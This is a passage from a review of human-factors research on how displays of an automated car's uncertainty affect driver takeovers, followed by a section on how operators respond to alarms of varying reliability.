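The effect on timing was small, though. Drivers took over about 0.16 seconds earlier for each extra point of awareness. By raising awareness, the boxes might therefore make a driver take over about a tenth of a second earlier, whereas driving at night delayed takeover by nearly 0.6 seconds. The link with awareness is also uncertain, because drivers filled in the questionnaire after each event, and someone who has just avoided a pedestrian may well feel more aware than someone who has just hit one.

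This experiment suggests that the improvements in fog and snow may not carry over to silent failures, in which the car detects no problem. A confidence gauge that stayed high could even make such failures worse. But the experiment does not rule out a benefit, because the researchers estimated that it had only a 43 percent chance of detecting a medium-sized effect of the display.

### Feeling prepared and being prepared

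It is easier to ask people about a display than to measure how they drive with it. *Investigating factors influencing takeover performance in conditionally automated driving* (Tekkesinoglu and Kunze, 2025) showed 60 people simulated takeovers online. (Lars Kunze, who co-wrote this paper, is not the Alexander Kunze who ran the fog experiment.) In some scenarios, an alert before the takeover request told participants to prepare. The scenarios also varied in traffic and what the person was doing at the time.

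Participants rated the scenarios with the early alert higher for amount of notice, how prepared they felt and how effective the alerts were. They also better understood the reason for the takeover request. Trust, fatigue and stress seemed to matter less with an early alert. The benefit was modest for people absorbed in a distracting task, who still found it hard to switch to driving.

These findings mainly describe what people thought of the alert. They do not show that anyone would have kept a larger margin in a moving car, or even in a full simulator, because a person can feel well prepared without having noticed the car in the next lane. The same caution applies to *Longitudinal effects of visualizing uncertainty of situation detection and prediction* (Jansen, Colley and colleagues, 2025), in which 50 people watched videos with uncertainty displays over three days and rated their trust,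 safety and workload, but were not asked to take over.

A display can even make drivers behave more safely while lowering their ratings of the system. In the experiment with coloured lights, drivers who read the explanations kept a larger margin but found the system less useful and less acceptable. In the experiment on silent failures, drivers who could see the car's planned path trusted it more, by 16 to 21 points on average, but the type of display did not significantly affect how often they took over in time. A manufacturer that chose its display by customer ratings alone might therefore reject one that improves safety, or keep one that increases trust without helping drivers take over.

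### A gauge or just an early warning?

The fog experiment doesn't show whether drivers were helped by seeing degrees of uncertainty or only by being warned earlier. The heartbeat reached its maximum 40 seconds before the takeover request, so drivers with the display had that long to prepare. The others had only the view of the fog until the alarm gave them seven seconds' notice. A single chime and the words "be ready to take over", given when the heartbeat reached its maximum, might have worked just as well. The face that Beller's team used increased the time to collision without showing degrees of uncertainty, which supports this possibility.

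Some evidence supports showing finer levels of uncertainty. Trust and the rate of letter searches changed gradually with the heartbeat, so drivers could tell the levels apart. That could help them divide their time sensibly over a long drive. But the experiment included only one failure, at the highest level, so it cannot show that the intermediate levels made anyone safer. To test this, researchers would need to compare a gauge with both no display and a single early alert that starts at the same moment as the gauge.

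The instructions may also have contributed. All drivers heard that the automation could fail, but only one group had a display, which was explained to them and changed with the fog. This may have taught them that fog impairs the car's sensors, which the other group had to guess. Trust ratings stayed flat among drivers without the display, which suggests that many of them did not guess this. If so, a sentence in the owner's manual or a short training session might provide part of the benefit, though people forget instructions and a display is there on every drive.

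### How much weight the results can bear

When fog or snow makes the displayed heartbeat speed up, the driver can look up and see the reason. Many other causes of uncertainty are invisible, such as a misaligned sensor or a stretch of road unlike anything in the training data. A driver who looks up and sees an empty, sunny road may conclude that the display is wrong. In the experiments by Helldin's team and by Kunze and colleagues, drivers could see the bad weather that the display was responding to, so the results may overstate how well these displays work when the cause is invisible.

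The heartbeat was also accurate by design, because the experimenters set its rate directly from the visibility and timed the failure for when it was fastest. A real car has to estimate its own uncertainty and will sometimes warn drivers needlessly. Drivers in a 20-minute experiment have little chance to discover this or to tire of the display. Kunze and colleagues staged only one failure because several in one drive would be unrealistic, but even one in 20 minutes is more frequent than in real systems.

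If the fog experiment had 17 drivers in each group, it was too small to reliably detect differences of less than about one standard deviation, the usual measure of how much people vary. It would miss a true difference half that size about seven times in ten. The takeover-time result is therefore only weak evidence that the heartbeat left reaction times unchanged, and the heartbeat may have shortened them slightly.

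The estimate of the margin is also imprecise. The published statistics imply a 95 percent confidence interval of about 0.1 to 2.1 extra seconds. With groups this small, only differences of at least 0.7 standard deviations are significant, so significant results tend to overstate the true effect. The difference in margin was 0.77 standard deviations. Kunze and colleagues also reported four measures of the takeover, which made it more likely that at least one would be significant by chance. A strict correction for this would lower the significance threshold from 0.05 to 0.0125. The difference in sideways acceleration would still be significant, but the difference in minimum time to collision would not.

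The finding is more credible because Beller's team found a longer time to collision with a different display, and because the changes in gaze, awareness and steering in the fog experiment all fit a larger margin. The display probably did help drivers in that situation, but the benefit could be much smaller than a second. Studies with larger samples do not settle the matter. Gerber and colleagues, for example, had 215 participants but analysed where people looked, not how safely they took over.

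The findings are also limited because nobody can get hurt in a simulator. Drivers may be more willing to keep working on a tablet in thick fog when a crash can't injure them. There would then be more inattention for a display to correct than on a real motorway, where fear might already make people look up. But after months of trouble-free commuting, real drivers may instead be less attentive than volunteers who know that researchers are watching them.

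Most of these experiments also don't measure unnecessary takeovers. A display that made drivers take over in every patch of fog would score well in an experiment that measured only the margin at the one real failure. The early takeovers in the experiment with coloured lights came before events that needed a driver, so they don't show how often the text would prompt unnecessary ones. Lee and Pitts did assess whether takeover decisions were correct in *Sometimes right, sometimes wrong*, a simulator experiment with 20 people. Drivers made more correct decisions when the displayed confidence matched the car's actual reliability.

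## Why do some displays help drivers anticipate trouble while others delay them?

The displays in the last section differed in too many ways for us to tell which features helped drivers. Some experiments have compared displays more directly by changing either the information drivers received or how they received it. These experiments show that a display can improve drivers' response to an emergency but make them worse at anticipating it.

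### Knowing the car's limits without knowing the traffic

*In-vehicle Displays to Support Driver Anticipation of Traffic Conflicts in Automated Vehicles* (He, Kanaan and Donmez) tested 48 drivers, half of them novices, in a simulated Level 2 car. The car kept to its lane and followed the vehicle ahead at a set distance. A small bonus encouraged drivers to do an optional word-matching task on a touchscreen. The car's automatic braking was limited to about 3 metres per second squared, well under half the strength of a hard stop, so it could not always avoid a collision if a nearby vehicle ahead braked sharply.

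The study had three groups of 16 drivers. The baseline group saw only whether the automation was on. The second group had a capability display, which drew up to four green bars on the road ahead. More bars meant that the automation could cope with harder braking by the vehicle in front. If that vehicle braked and the automation could cope, the bars turned orange. If it could not, they turned red and the car issued a takeover request with a brake symbol and three beeps. The third group had all of this plus a traffic map, a small diagram in the corner of the windscreen that showed the vehicles involved in a developing conflict and the paths they might take.

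Each driver met eight situations that an attentive person could see coming. In one, a slow tractor forced a line of four vehicles to brake one after another, and the first clues appeared about 37 seconds before the vehicle directly ahead braked. In the other situations, drivers had about 10 to 13 seconds. The automation could handle four of the eight situations alone, but the driver had to intervene in the rest to avoid a collision.

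He and colleagues counted a driver as anticipating if, before the conflict became unmistakable, they acted (such as by braking) or prepared to act (such as by moving a foot towards the pedal). The odds of anticipating, meaning the chance of anticipating divided by the chance of not anticipating, were 3.8 times as high in the baseline group as with the capability display. With the traffic map added, the odds were 2.6 times those of the baseline group. If baseline drivers had anticipated 30 percent of the situations, these ratios would mean about 10 percent with the capability display and 53 percent with the map added. Some drivers with the capability display prepared early, but no driver in that group acted early in any of the group's 128 situations.

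Eye tracking showed a similar difference. Drivers with the capability display took longer than either of the other groups to notice the clues on the road, and spent less time looking at them. Once the clues appeared, the other two groups looked at the touchscreen less, while drivers with the capability display showed no significant drop.

Even so, the capability display improved safety when drivers had to intervene. He and colleagues measured this by the minimum gap time, the smallest distance to the vehicle ahead divided by the car's own speed. At 80 km/h, a gap of one second is about 22 metres. Drivers with the capability display kept a larger gap than the baseline group (p = 0.046), and drivers with the map kept a larger gap still (p = 0.03).

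### How drivers can anticipate less and still be safer

These findings are consistent because a takeover request helps drivers who have not anticipated the danger. The baseline group received no takeover request, so a driver in that group who missed the clues might not notice the danger until very late.

In an invented example, a driver who anticipates the danger keeps a gap of 2 seconds. A driver taken by surprise keeps 1 second if the car issues a request and 0.6 seconds if it does not. The table combines these gaps with the shares of drivers given above.

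| Display | Share who anticipate | Average gap if the request works | Average gap if no request comes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 30% | No request available | 1.02 s |
| Capability | 10% | 1.10 s | 0.74 s |
| Capability and traffic map | 53% | 1.53 s | 1.34 s |

The capability display beats the baseline when the request works, even though only a third as many drivers anticipate trouble, but it is the worst of the three when the request doesn't work. With these numbers, the request would have to work in about 78 percent of dangerous situations for the capability display to match the baseline, and in the experiment it always worked. Drivers who stop watching the road are therefore more exposed to failures that the car does not foresee, which a later section covers.

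In situations the automation could handle, however, drivers with the capability display came closer to the vehicle ahead than either of the other groups. These drivers may have over-relied on the automation, as He and colleagues infer from the overall pattern, but not intervening was also the correct decision in these situations. It reduced their margin somewhat, and the automation coped as the display indicated it would.

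Not all the extra anticipation was useful. Whether a situation required the driver to intervene had no significant effect on how often drivers anticipated it, so drivers with the map probably prepared for many conflicts that the car could have handled. Preparing by holding a foot over the brake takes little effort, but braking early for every possible conflict would produce many unnecessary interventions. The map's advantage over the baseline was significant only when the researchers counted preparation as well as action.

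### Why the green bars did not help drivers look ahead

The bars showed how well the car could respond to the vehicle directly in front at the current distance. A tractor further up the road did not change that distance until the vehicle in front braked. The bars could stay green while the whole line of traffic was slowing, so a driver who took green to mean all was well had little reason to look up. The request gave no advance notice either, because it came when the vehicle ahead's brake lights went on or another vehicle began to cut in, and by then a driver watching the road could see the danger too.

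Unlike the bars, the traffic map showed drivers what the surrounding vehicles were doing. A driver who sees vehicles bunching up behind a tractor can work out that the one in front will soon brake. Drivers with the map anticipated trouble more often than baseline drivers, although they did not look at the clues outside significantly more. This suggests that the map helped them understand what they saw, as the short explanations in the experiment with coloured lights may have done.

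Trust does not explain the difference between the displays, because both raised it, but one reduced anticipation and the other increased it. Compared with the baseline, trust in the automation was 1.6 points higher on a seven-point scale with the capability display and 0.9 points higher with the map added. Drivers may have trusted the car to do different things. For example, someone can trust it to brake gently for the vehicle in front without trusting it to watch the traffic beyond.

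The map helped experienced drivers most. They kept a larger gap with it than with either of the other displays, and larger than novices kept with the map. Novices using the map took fewer long glances at the touchscreen than experienced drivers did, so inattention doesn't explain their smaller gap. He and colleagues suggest that experienced drivers understood the map faster. If so, a display that requires interpretation may be least useful to the drivers who most need help anticipating trouble.

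The map in this experiment was also better than a real one would be. It showed only the vehicles that mattered, so drivers did not have to pick them out, and the simulator supplied their positions without error. A real car would need other vehicles and roadside equipment to send it much of this information.

Every driver who saw green bars also got takeover requests, so the experiment can't show whether the bars or the promise of a request made drivers wait. To separate the two, researchers need to compare drivers who get only requests with drivers who get requests and a gauge.

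### A falling gauge against a single request

Hopkins (2019), in *Human Automation Coordination*, compared two displays with 36 drivers, aged 25 to 30, who had never used automated steering or speed control. Each drove a simulated Level 2 car with and without a display. For 19 of them, the display was a takeover request that showed a picture of hands on a steering wheel and beeped loudly six seconds before a failure. The other 17 had a seven-bar gauge, which Hopkins copied from Helldin's experiment in snow and moved to the windscreen. It fell by one bar at 26, 20 and 14 seconds before the failure. At six seconds it fell again, turned orange and gave the same beep as the takeover request.

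The car failed in two ways. At a junction, it followed the line at the edge of the road into a turning lane. Hopkins had taught the drivers that junctions could confuse the steering, so they could anticipate this failure. On a straight road, the car veered to the right for no visible reason. The table shows the average time at which drivers switched off the automated steering and how many did so before the failure began.

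| Group | Junction: average takeover | Junction: acted before failure | Straight road: average takeover | Straight road: acted before failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request group, no display | 0.82 s after failure | 5% | 1.20 s after failure | 0% |
| Request group, with request | 0.65 s before failure | 37% | 0.56 s before failure | 41% |
| Gauge group, no display | 0.26 s after failure | 18% | 1.22 s after failure | 0% |
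| Gauge group, with gauge | 3.02 s before failure | 94% | 2.71 s before failure | 82% |

Both displays made drivers act earlier, but the gauge had a larger effect. After adjusting for how each group drove without a display, the gauge brought takeover forward by 1.8 seconds more than the request did at the junction, and by 2.2 seconds more on the straight road.

The beep probably explains part of the gauge's effect, since the silent fall from six bars to three seems to have done little to interrupt drivers. Drivers with the gauge took hold of the wheel about five seconds before the failure on average, about a second after the beep, so most of them seem to have kept their hands off the wheel through the first 20 seconds of falling bars. In the last 30 seconds before a failure, the two displays also did not differ significantly in how much they reduced work on a touchscreen task.

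The gauge's bars may have mattered more once drivers were holding the wheel. With the request, drivers held it for about three seconds on average before switching off the automated steering, compared with about two seconds with the gauge. A driver who knows that reliability has been falling for 20 seconds may need less persuading to take over than one who has only just heard of a problem.

Acting earlier did not always improve control. At the junction, drivers with the gauge steered more smoothly than drivers with the request. On the straight road, Hopkins found no significant difference between the displays in steering or in how well drivers kept to the lane. Both displays were much better than no display. The gauge group's car spent an average of 0.3 seconds outside its lane with the gauge and 2.0 seconds with no display, while the request group's car spent 0.8 seconds outside its lane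 with the request and 2.6 seconds with no display.

### When the road gives no clue

Drivers in the fog and snow experiments could see why the car was having difficulty, so the results on the straight road help answer how much a display helps when they can't. Without a display, Hopkins's drivers took hold of the wheel 1.85 seconds earlier at the junction than on the straight road, and did about a third less of the touchscreen task beforehand. They were using the junction as a warning. The straight road gave them no such warning, and a display helped them more there. With the request, they took hold of the wheel 5.0 seconds earlier than without a display on the straight road, and 2.4 seconds earlier at the junction. With the gauge, they did so 6.3 and 3.7 seconds earlier.

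A display can therefore help even when the driver looks up and sees nothing wrong, at least if the driver has learned to trust it. The drivers in Hopkins's study had good reason to trust it, because each failure came exactly when the display indicated. They had also experienced failures in a practice drive.

The comparison favoured the gauge, as Hopkins points out. Every fall in the gauge was followed by a failure, so it worked partly by giving drivers a longer warning. A realistic gauge would often fall and then recover, and drivers who took over at every fall would often do so unnecessarily. The experiment therefore shows that drivers acted earlier with the gauge, but not that they could tell when they needed to act.

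The instructions also differed: Hopkins told drivers with the gauge that they could take over whenever they thought it necessary, without waiting for the orange warning. Drivers with the request heard only that they should take over when it appeared. Some of the gauge's advantage may have come from this permission. The steering also stayed automated until drivers pressed a button or turned the wheel by five degrees, and Hopkins suspects that some thought holding the wheel was enough to take over.

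Hopkins's results seem to contradict those of He and colleagues, whose drivers never acted before a request when they had capability bars. The timing of the request explains much of the difference. Hopkins's drivers could wait for the beep and still have six seconds to spare, whereas drivers in the other experiment who waited for the request had already lost the chance to act early. The displays also showed different things. Hopkins's gauge fell because a failure was approaching, so it worked as a forecast. The green bars showed what the car could handle at that moment, but not what the traffic was about to do.

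### Bars beside a film, or no film

Even a good forecast doesn't help a driver who ignores it. Gerber and colleagues studied this problem with their 215 drivers, who watched short documentaries on the windscreen during a 14-minute automated drive. One group had only the video, and the other three also had the coloured bars, the "check environment" interruptions or both.

The bars did not make drivers look at the video less. The table gives the average time each group spent looking at the area of the windscreen where the video played. The last column is the difference between the two before it.

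| Group | Whole drive | Low or medium uncertainty | High uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video only | 473 s | 430 s | 44 s |
| Bars | 512 s | 465 s | 46 s |
| Interruption | 376 s | 352 s | 25 s |
| Bars and interruption | 355 s | 332 s | 23 s |

Drivers with the bars spent 39 seconds longer looking at the video than drivers without them, although the difference was not significant. Even when uncertainty was high and the bars were red, the two groups looked at the video area for about the same time. Interrupting the picture reduced total viewing time by 97 seconds, and combining the interruption with the bars reduced it by 119 seconds. Both reductions were significant, but they did not differ significantly from each other.

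The interruptions stopped drivers from watching the film while the picture was missing, but about four-fifths of the reduction in viewing came while the picture was showing. After an interruption ended, drivers kept glancing at the road at intervals, even on stretches of motorway where the car had little difficulty. Gerber and colleagues call these glances echoes and suggest that the message reminded drivers of their duty to stay ready, though the experiment did not test this explanation.

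They attribute the weak effect of the bars to leaving the decision to the driver. Someone absorbed in a film has to notice the bars, judge whether the situation is serious and then choose to look away from the film. The interruption removes that choice. Drivers may also have used the bars as an excuse not to look at the road, since glancing at something beside the video takes less effort. Something similar happened with the green capability bars, but the gaze data cannot confirm that it happened here.

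The interruptions seemed to do the drivers little harm. The groups did not differ significantly in how well they remembered the documentaries or how usable they found the car, perhaps because the sound kept playing. Someone trying to read subtitles or write a message might mind them more.

The case for interruptions is incomplete because the researchers did not measure takeovers. They did ask drivers to press a button whenever they saw certain roadside signs, but the groups did not differ significantly in how many signs they noticed or how quickly they responded, so more time looking at the road did not clearly help drivers notice more on it. The video was also partly transparent, so drivers counted as watching it may sometimes have been looking at the road behind it.

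### Sound, vibration and light at the edge of vision

A sound or vibration can reach drivers wherever they are looking. *Communication of Uncertainty Information in Cooperative, Automated Driving* (2023) describes a virtual reality experiment with 34 people in which pictures, sounds or vibrations conveyed the car's confidence. It reports that sounds and vibrations improved trust, perceived safety and the general experience compared with no display. People also worked less on another task in critical situations when the car's confidence was shown. They may therefore accept such signals, though none of these results concerns safety margin.

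The main problem with the heartbeat display was that drivers had to keep checking it, so in a later simulator experiment Kunze's team combined a display at the edge of the driver's vision with vibrations in the seat. According to *Feeling Uncertain* (Krüger, Driessen and colleagues, 2020), drivers reported less workload, divided their attention better and took over better than with a visual display that they had to look at directly. In a separate test of seat vibrations, people found signals of rising uncertainty more intuitive than signals of falling uncertainty. This helps designers, because drivers have more need to know when uncertainty is rising.

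### A vague warning early or a precise one late

Designers who use sound or vibration have to decide how certain the system should be before it gives a signal. Krüger and colleagues studied this with a belt containing 16 small motors. Their 14 participants drove the simulated car themselves, so the belt conveyed doubt about where other vehicles were, not about whether an automated controller could cope. When the belt detected a vehicle on a collision course less than nine seconds away, it vibrated on the side facing that vehicle, and more strongly as the vehicle got closer.

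In one test, participants wearing a vibrating belt drove at about 120 km/h through a foggy tunnel where they could see only 33 metres, or about one second, ahead. Beyond that distance, the sensors could detect another vehicle but not which lane it was in. One version of the belt stayed silent until the lane could be identified. The other signalled the uncertainty with a vibration that swept back and forth across the part of the waist corresponding to both lanes. Driessen (2019), in a thesis also called *Feeling Uncertain*, describes the silent version as a more conservative system that gives information only above a certain level of confidence.

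When a slow vehicle was ahead in the driver's lane, the uncertain signals more than doubled the safety margin, raising the average minimum time to collision from 1.24 to 2.59 seconds. Participants also reported less workload. Precise information was better still, with a margin of 3.92 seconds on a foggy road where the sensors could always identify the lane.

The benefit probably came mostly from the earlier warning. A driver at 120 km/h closes on a vehicle doing 80 km/h at about 11 metres per second. The uncertain signal started nine seconds before a collision, when the slower vehicle was about 100 metres away. The silent version started at 33 metres, which left three seconds. A driver who knows that something is ahead but not which lane it is in can slow down and decide later whether to change lanes. Krüger and colleagues did not test an equally early signal without the sweeping pattern,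 so they cannot show that the pattern itself helped.

Hiding uncertain information was harmful here because the driver had no better source of information. In rain that affected the sensors but left the driver's view clear, the uncertain signals made no significant difference to workload or satisfaction. They did not seem to annoy anyone, but a study of 14 people on short drives is too small to establish that. The belt also signaled only real vehicles, so the experiment did not measure the effect of the extra false alerts that a lower threshold would normally produce.

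When a system is silent, the driver also cannot tell whether the road is clear or the system has detected something but not yet with enough certainty to report it. Krüger and colleagues raise a similar concern about systems that would switch themselves off whenever they estimated that the driver already understood the situation.

### Colours, shapes and separate functions

Visual displays also vary in how easily people can read them at a glance. Kunze and colleagues studied augmented reality displays, which draw signs over the driver's view of the road. They asked 46 people to arrange pictures of a road scene in order of urgency. Each set of three pictures varied one feature, such as colour, size, blur or movement. The researchers scored how consistently people ordered the pictures, and the most common score was 1 for every feature. Colour averaged highest, at 0.96 for signs about steering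 and 0.99 for signs about speed. Blur averaged 0.77 for steering and 0.59 for speed.

A sign that fades as the automation's confidence falls is a poor choice for a car, even though it represents uncertainty quite naturally. Drivers should pay more attention to a function that may be about to fail, not less. Blur works better on maps, where it is a standard way to show uncertain data and readers can reasonably pay less attention to a blurred area. In early trials, people also struggled with the words "uncertainty" and "reliability", so the researchers asked about urgency instead. This tested whether people could tell how soon to respond, which is useful, but not whether they understood that the automation was uncertain.

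Kunze and colleagues designed separate signs for steering and speed so that drivers who doubted one function would not also doubt the other. The sorting task could not test this because participants did not drive. The capability display tested by He and colleagues also had separate signs, with bars across the road for braking and bars along it for steering. The automated steering never failed in their experiment, so the results do not show whether separating the functions helped.

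Drivers still have to look at a sign when it is on the windscreen. Kunze and colleagues cite evidence that drivers reading a display that floats in front of the road can focus on it and miss what is behind it, so they favour signs attached to features of the road itself. The green capability bars were attached in this way and still reduced attention to the traffic further ahead, so the position of a sign cannot make up for missing information.

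### Which features capture attention

Some of these features can get a distracted driver's attention, while others work only if the driver checks them. The table also lists each feature's main weakness, sometimes inferred from how the feature works.

| Feature | How a driver learns of a change | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Gauge or bars that change silently | By checking them | A driver absorbed in something else may not look |
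| Traffic map or written reason | By checking it, unless a sound or light draws attention to it | Reading it takes time and sometimes experience |
| Colour change or flash | By seeing it directly or at the edge of vision | It is easy to miss when looking elsewhere |
| Interrupted video | The picture disappears | It works only for people watching the car's own screen |
| Sound or vibration | By hearing or feeling it, wherever they look | Frequent signals interrupt other work, and a simple beep gives no reason |

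Getting drivers' attention is different from helping them anticipate trouble. Hopkins's beep got nearly everyone's hands onto the wheel, but most drivers who had only the request still waited until the failure began. The traffic map helped drivers anticipate, but someone asleep or absorbed in a film would gain nothing from it. A sensible design would combine a sound or vibration that makes the driver look up early enough to prepare with a simple picture or phrase that shows what to look for. None of these experiments compared that combination with each of its parts alone.

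To limit interruptions, Kunze's team used the seat vibration only for the highest level of uncertainty and showed smaller changes on the display at the edge of the driver's vision.

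## Do operators learn to ignore low-confidence warnings?

People learn to ignore warnings that usually turn out to be false. In simulated control rooms, they answer fewer alerts as the share of real ones falls, and some stop answering altogether. Alerts that show how likely a problem is help people ignore false alarms, but do not always help them catch more real problems. Most of this evidence concerns alarms about plant or engine faults, not displays of a controller's own confidence. It is still relevant because low-confidence warnings also often appear when no problem follows.

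### Why most warnings about rare problems are false

An alarm's positive predictive value depends on how common real problems are, as well as on how well the alarm detects them. Let b be the share of cases with a real problem, h the share of those problems that set off an alert, and a the share of harmless cases that also set one off. Then

positive predictive value = bh / (bh + (1 − b)a).

Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, ran four experiments with 256 students in which an alarm went off for 80 percent of faults and 40 percent of harmless cases. They varied the share of real alerts from 10 to 90 percent by changing only how common faults were. At those rates, one alert in ten is real when about one case in 19 is faulty, and half are real when a third are faulty.

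A better detector reduces the problem but does not remove it. Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995), in *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger*, point out that even very sensitive detectors often have a low positive predictive value. Bustamante and Bliss (2005), in *Effects of Workload and Likelihood Information on Human Response to Alarm Signals*, simulated an alarm that caught 99 percent of engine problems and gave a false alert in about 5 percent of the seconds without one. Because engine problems arose in just 1 percent of seconds, a half-hour session had 18 true alerts and 82 false ones.

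### Answering some of the alerts

In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability* (1995), Bliss, Gilson and Deaton gave 138 students a demanding computer task and interrupted it with alarms that were true 25, 50 or 75 percent of the time. About 90 percent of the students matched their response rate to the share of true alarms. This is called probability matching, and someone doing it would answer about a quarter of the alarms when a quarter were true. The rest took an all-or-none approach. In his doctoral thesis, *The Cry-Wolf Phenomenon* (1993), Bliss also reported that the importance of the alarm and the difficulty of the main task changed responses modestly.

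Matching, or answering alerts at the rate they turn out to be real, is a poor strategy when all the alerts look the same, because the operator can't tell which ones to answer. If 25 out of 100 alerts are real, an operator who answers one in four would catch about six real problems, miss 19 and respond unnecessarily to 19 false alerts.

The cost-based threshold described earlier leads to a different policy. If a miss is nine times as bad as an unnecessary response, a person should answer all of these alerts. Counting each unnecessary response as one unit of harm, answering all 100 alerts results in 75 units, matching in about 188, and ignoring them all in 225. If the two errors are equally bad, ignoring every alert is best, with 25 units against about 38 for matching. Matching is never better than both extremes, because the expected harm changes linearly with the share of alerts answered.

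In the first experiment by Manzey and colleagues, 56 students supervised a simulated chemical plant. They seem to be the same 56 people as in the earlier study of trust ratings. About six containers a minute passed a control station, where a light turned green or red. After a red light, the students had five seconds to decide whether to send the container for rework, and they could not check whether the light was right. They earned two points for a correct decision and lost two for a wrong one. At the same time, they worked out how much of various chemicals to order, earning 1.5 points an order.

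By the second half of the experiment, students whose alarms were real 10 percent of the time answered about 16 percent of them, while those whose alarms were real 70 or 90 percent of the time answered nearly all. Individual responses to the less reliable alarms varied widely, although the averages looked like probability matching, in which people answer about the same share of alarms as are real. Of the 35 students whose alarms were real half the time or less, 16 ignored more than nine in ten, 16 answered some, and three answered nearly all.

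When more than half of the alarm's alerts were false, ignoring it was reasonable under these rules because doing so earned more points on the alarm task and left more time for orders. Before the test, the students had also practised with feedback on every error and seen a table of the alarm's record, which may have encouraged them to respond to every alert or to none. However, the rules treated a missed fault as no worse than an unnecessary repair, which is rarely true in a real plant.

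### Sorting alerts by likelihood

A likelihood alarm gives people a basis for choosing which alerts to answer. *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems* (Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk) describes an earlier experiment with the same simulated plant. One group had a binary alarm whose alerts were real 43 percent of the time, and answered about 70 percent of them. Another group had a three-stage alarm that divided the same alerts into red alarms, which were real 88 percent of the time, and yellow warnings, which were real 29 percent of the time. This group answered 99 percent of the red alarms but only 31 percent of the yellow warnings.

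The cry-wolf effect persisted with the three-stage alarm. People responded to only 47 percent of all alerts, but most of the alerts they ignored were warnings, which were less likely to be real.

Wiczorek and colleagues then tested whether a fourth stage would help further. Each of 44 students used a binary, three-stage or four-stage alarm. In every group, 30 of the 100 containers were faulty and the alarm gave 68 alerts. The students could not check the alerts, but they practised with feedback and learned what share of the alerts at each stage were real.

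| Alarm | Alert colour | Alerts | Share real | Alerts answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary | Red | 68 | 43% | 38 |
| Three-stage | Red | 16 | 88% | 16 |
| Three-stage | Yellow | 52 | 29% | 12 |
| Four-stage | Red | 16 | 88% | 16 |
| Four-stage | Amber | 18 | 50% | 12 |
| Four-stage | Yellow | 34 | 18% | 1 |

These figures are enough to estimate how many responses were correct. Students could not distinguish real from false alerts of the same colour, so the alerts they answered should have been real about as often as the others of that colour. With four stages, for example, they answered all 16 red alarms, 14 of which were real. They also answered 12 amber warnings, half of which should have been real, and one yellow warning, which had about a 0.2 chance of being real. That gives an estimated 14 + 6 + 0.2 = 20.2 correct responses.

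| Alarm | Correct responses | Unnecessary responses | Real alerts ignored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary | 16.2 | 21.8 | 12.8 |
| Three-stage | 17.5 | 10.5 | 11.5 |
| Four-stage | 20.2 | 8.8 | 8.8 |

In the experiment, students made significantly fewer wrong decisions with three stages than with two, and fewer still with four. They did not answer significantly fewer alerts overall, so the improvement came mostly from better responses.

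The improvement came from fewer unnecessary repairs. Missed faults, the more dangerous error, did not fall significantly. By the estimates above, people missed about four fewer faults with four stages than with two, but a difference of that size could easily fail to reach significance with groups of about 15. With three stages, the estimated reduction is only about one fault.

The improvement was so small because people who ignored most of the yellow warnings were bound to miss many real faults. Of the 29 real alerts from the three-stage alarm, 14 were red and 15 were yellow. A yellow warning was much less likely to be real than a red alarm, but there were many more yellow warnings.

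Whether this was a good result depends on the cost of a miss. Suppose again that a miss costs nine times as much as an unnecessary repair. The students' choices would then cost an estimated 137 units with the binary alarm, 114 with three stages and 88 with four. Answering all 68 alerts would have cost only 39, not counting the time taken from other work. The extra stages helped, but even the students with the best alarm ignored too many warnings for a plant where missed faults are that costly.

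### A stricter alarm with only two stages

Students with the four-stage alarm ignored 33 of the 34 yellow warnings, treating them much like green lights. Wiczorek and colleagues therefore wondered whether the extra stages mattered, since people might have done equally well with a binary alarm that sounded only at amber or above.

The same Berlin laboratory later tested this in an experiment with results from 59 people. About 69 percent of the stricter alarm's alerts were real. It gave no alert for six or seven of the 30 faults, whereas the sensitive binary alarm missed about one. Yet people using the stricter alarm missed fewer faults in total than people using any of the other alarms, because they answered all its alerts. Users of the sensitive binary alarm ignored many of its alerts. In this experiment, the three-stage alarm was not significantly better than the sensitive binary one.

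There are good reasons to be cautious about this argument against adding warning levels. An organisation can train or require people to answer yellow warnings, but neither measure helps when no alert is given. Designers may also be unwilling to build an alarm they know will miss faults, since they could be blamed for an accident. A stricter threshold is easier to defend when problems develop slowly, because it may only delay the alert.

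Nearly a third of the containers in this experiment were faulty, far more than in most real systems. When faults are very rare, most alerts can be false even with a high alarm threshold. Raising the threshold might then miss real faults without making operators trust the remaining alerts enough to respond.

### When likelihood alarms do reduce misses

Likelihood information helped people catch more real problems in the experiment by Bustamante and Bliss. Thirty students did two simplified flying tasks on one screen while an alarm on a second screen, at right angles to the first, warned of engine problems. To respond, students had to turn to the second screen and look up the engine's temperature and pressure. Each student used a binary alarm and a likelihood alarm for half an hour each.

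The students answered 80 percent of true alerts with the likelihood alarm, up from 56 percent with the binary one. They answered 27 percent of false alerts, down from 54 percent. The increase for true alerts was larger when the flying tasks were harder.

The results probably differ from those of the plant experiments mainly because this alarm was much better at separating real problems from false ones. Students who answered only top-stage alerts would catch 14 of the 18 engine problems (78 percent), but in the plant experiments they would catch only 14 of the 29 faulty containers that set off an alert (48 percent). A likelihood alarm can therefore reduce misses if it puts most real problems in the stage that people answer.

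The scoring also gave the students good reason to ignore the low-likelihood alerts. Students gained three points for checking a true alert and fixing the problem, and lost three for ignoring it. Checking a false alert and then cancelling it gained nothing overall, while ignoring it gained one point. Checking was therefore worthwhile when an alert had more than a one-in-seven chance (about 14 percent) of being true. The binary alerts were true 18 percent of the time, just above that level, so the students should have checked them all. The low-likelihood alerts were true only 5 percent of the time, so students would score higher on average by ignoring them.

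### Late responses

Frequent false alarms may lead operators to respond too late, even if they still answer every alert. Getty and colleagues, as reported by Manzey and colleagues, found that responses were mostly quick when at least 39 percent of warnings were real, but slow when only 25 percent were. Counting responses without timing them would not reveal this form of the cry-wolf effect.

Extra alert levels can also slow people down. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*, Wickens and Colcombe report two experiments, each with 12 student pilots. The pilots used a joystick to keep a moving cursor on target while they watched a traffic display for aircraft that would pass within three miles. Overall, they responded no faster to an alert with a middle level for borderline cases than to a two-level alert.

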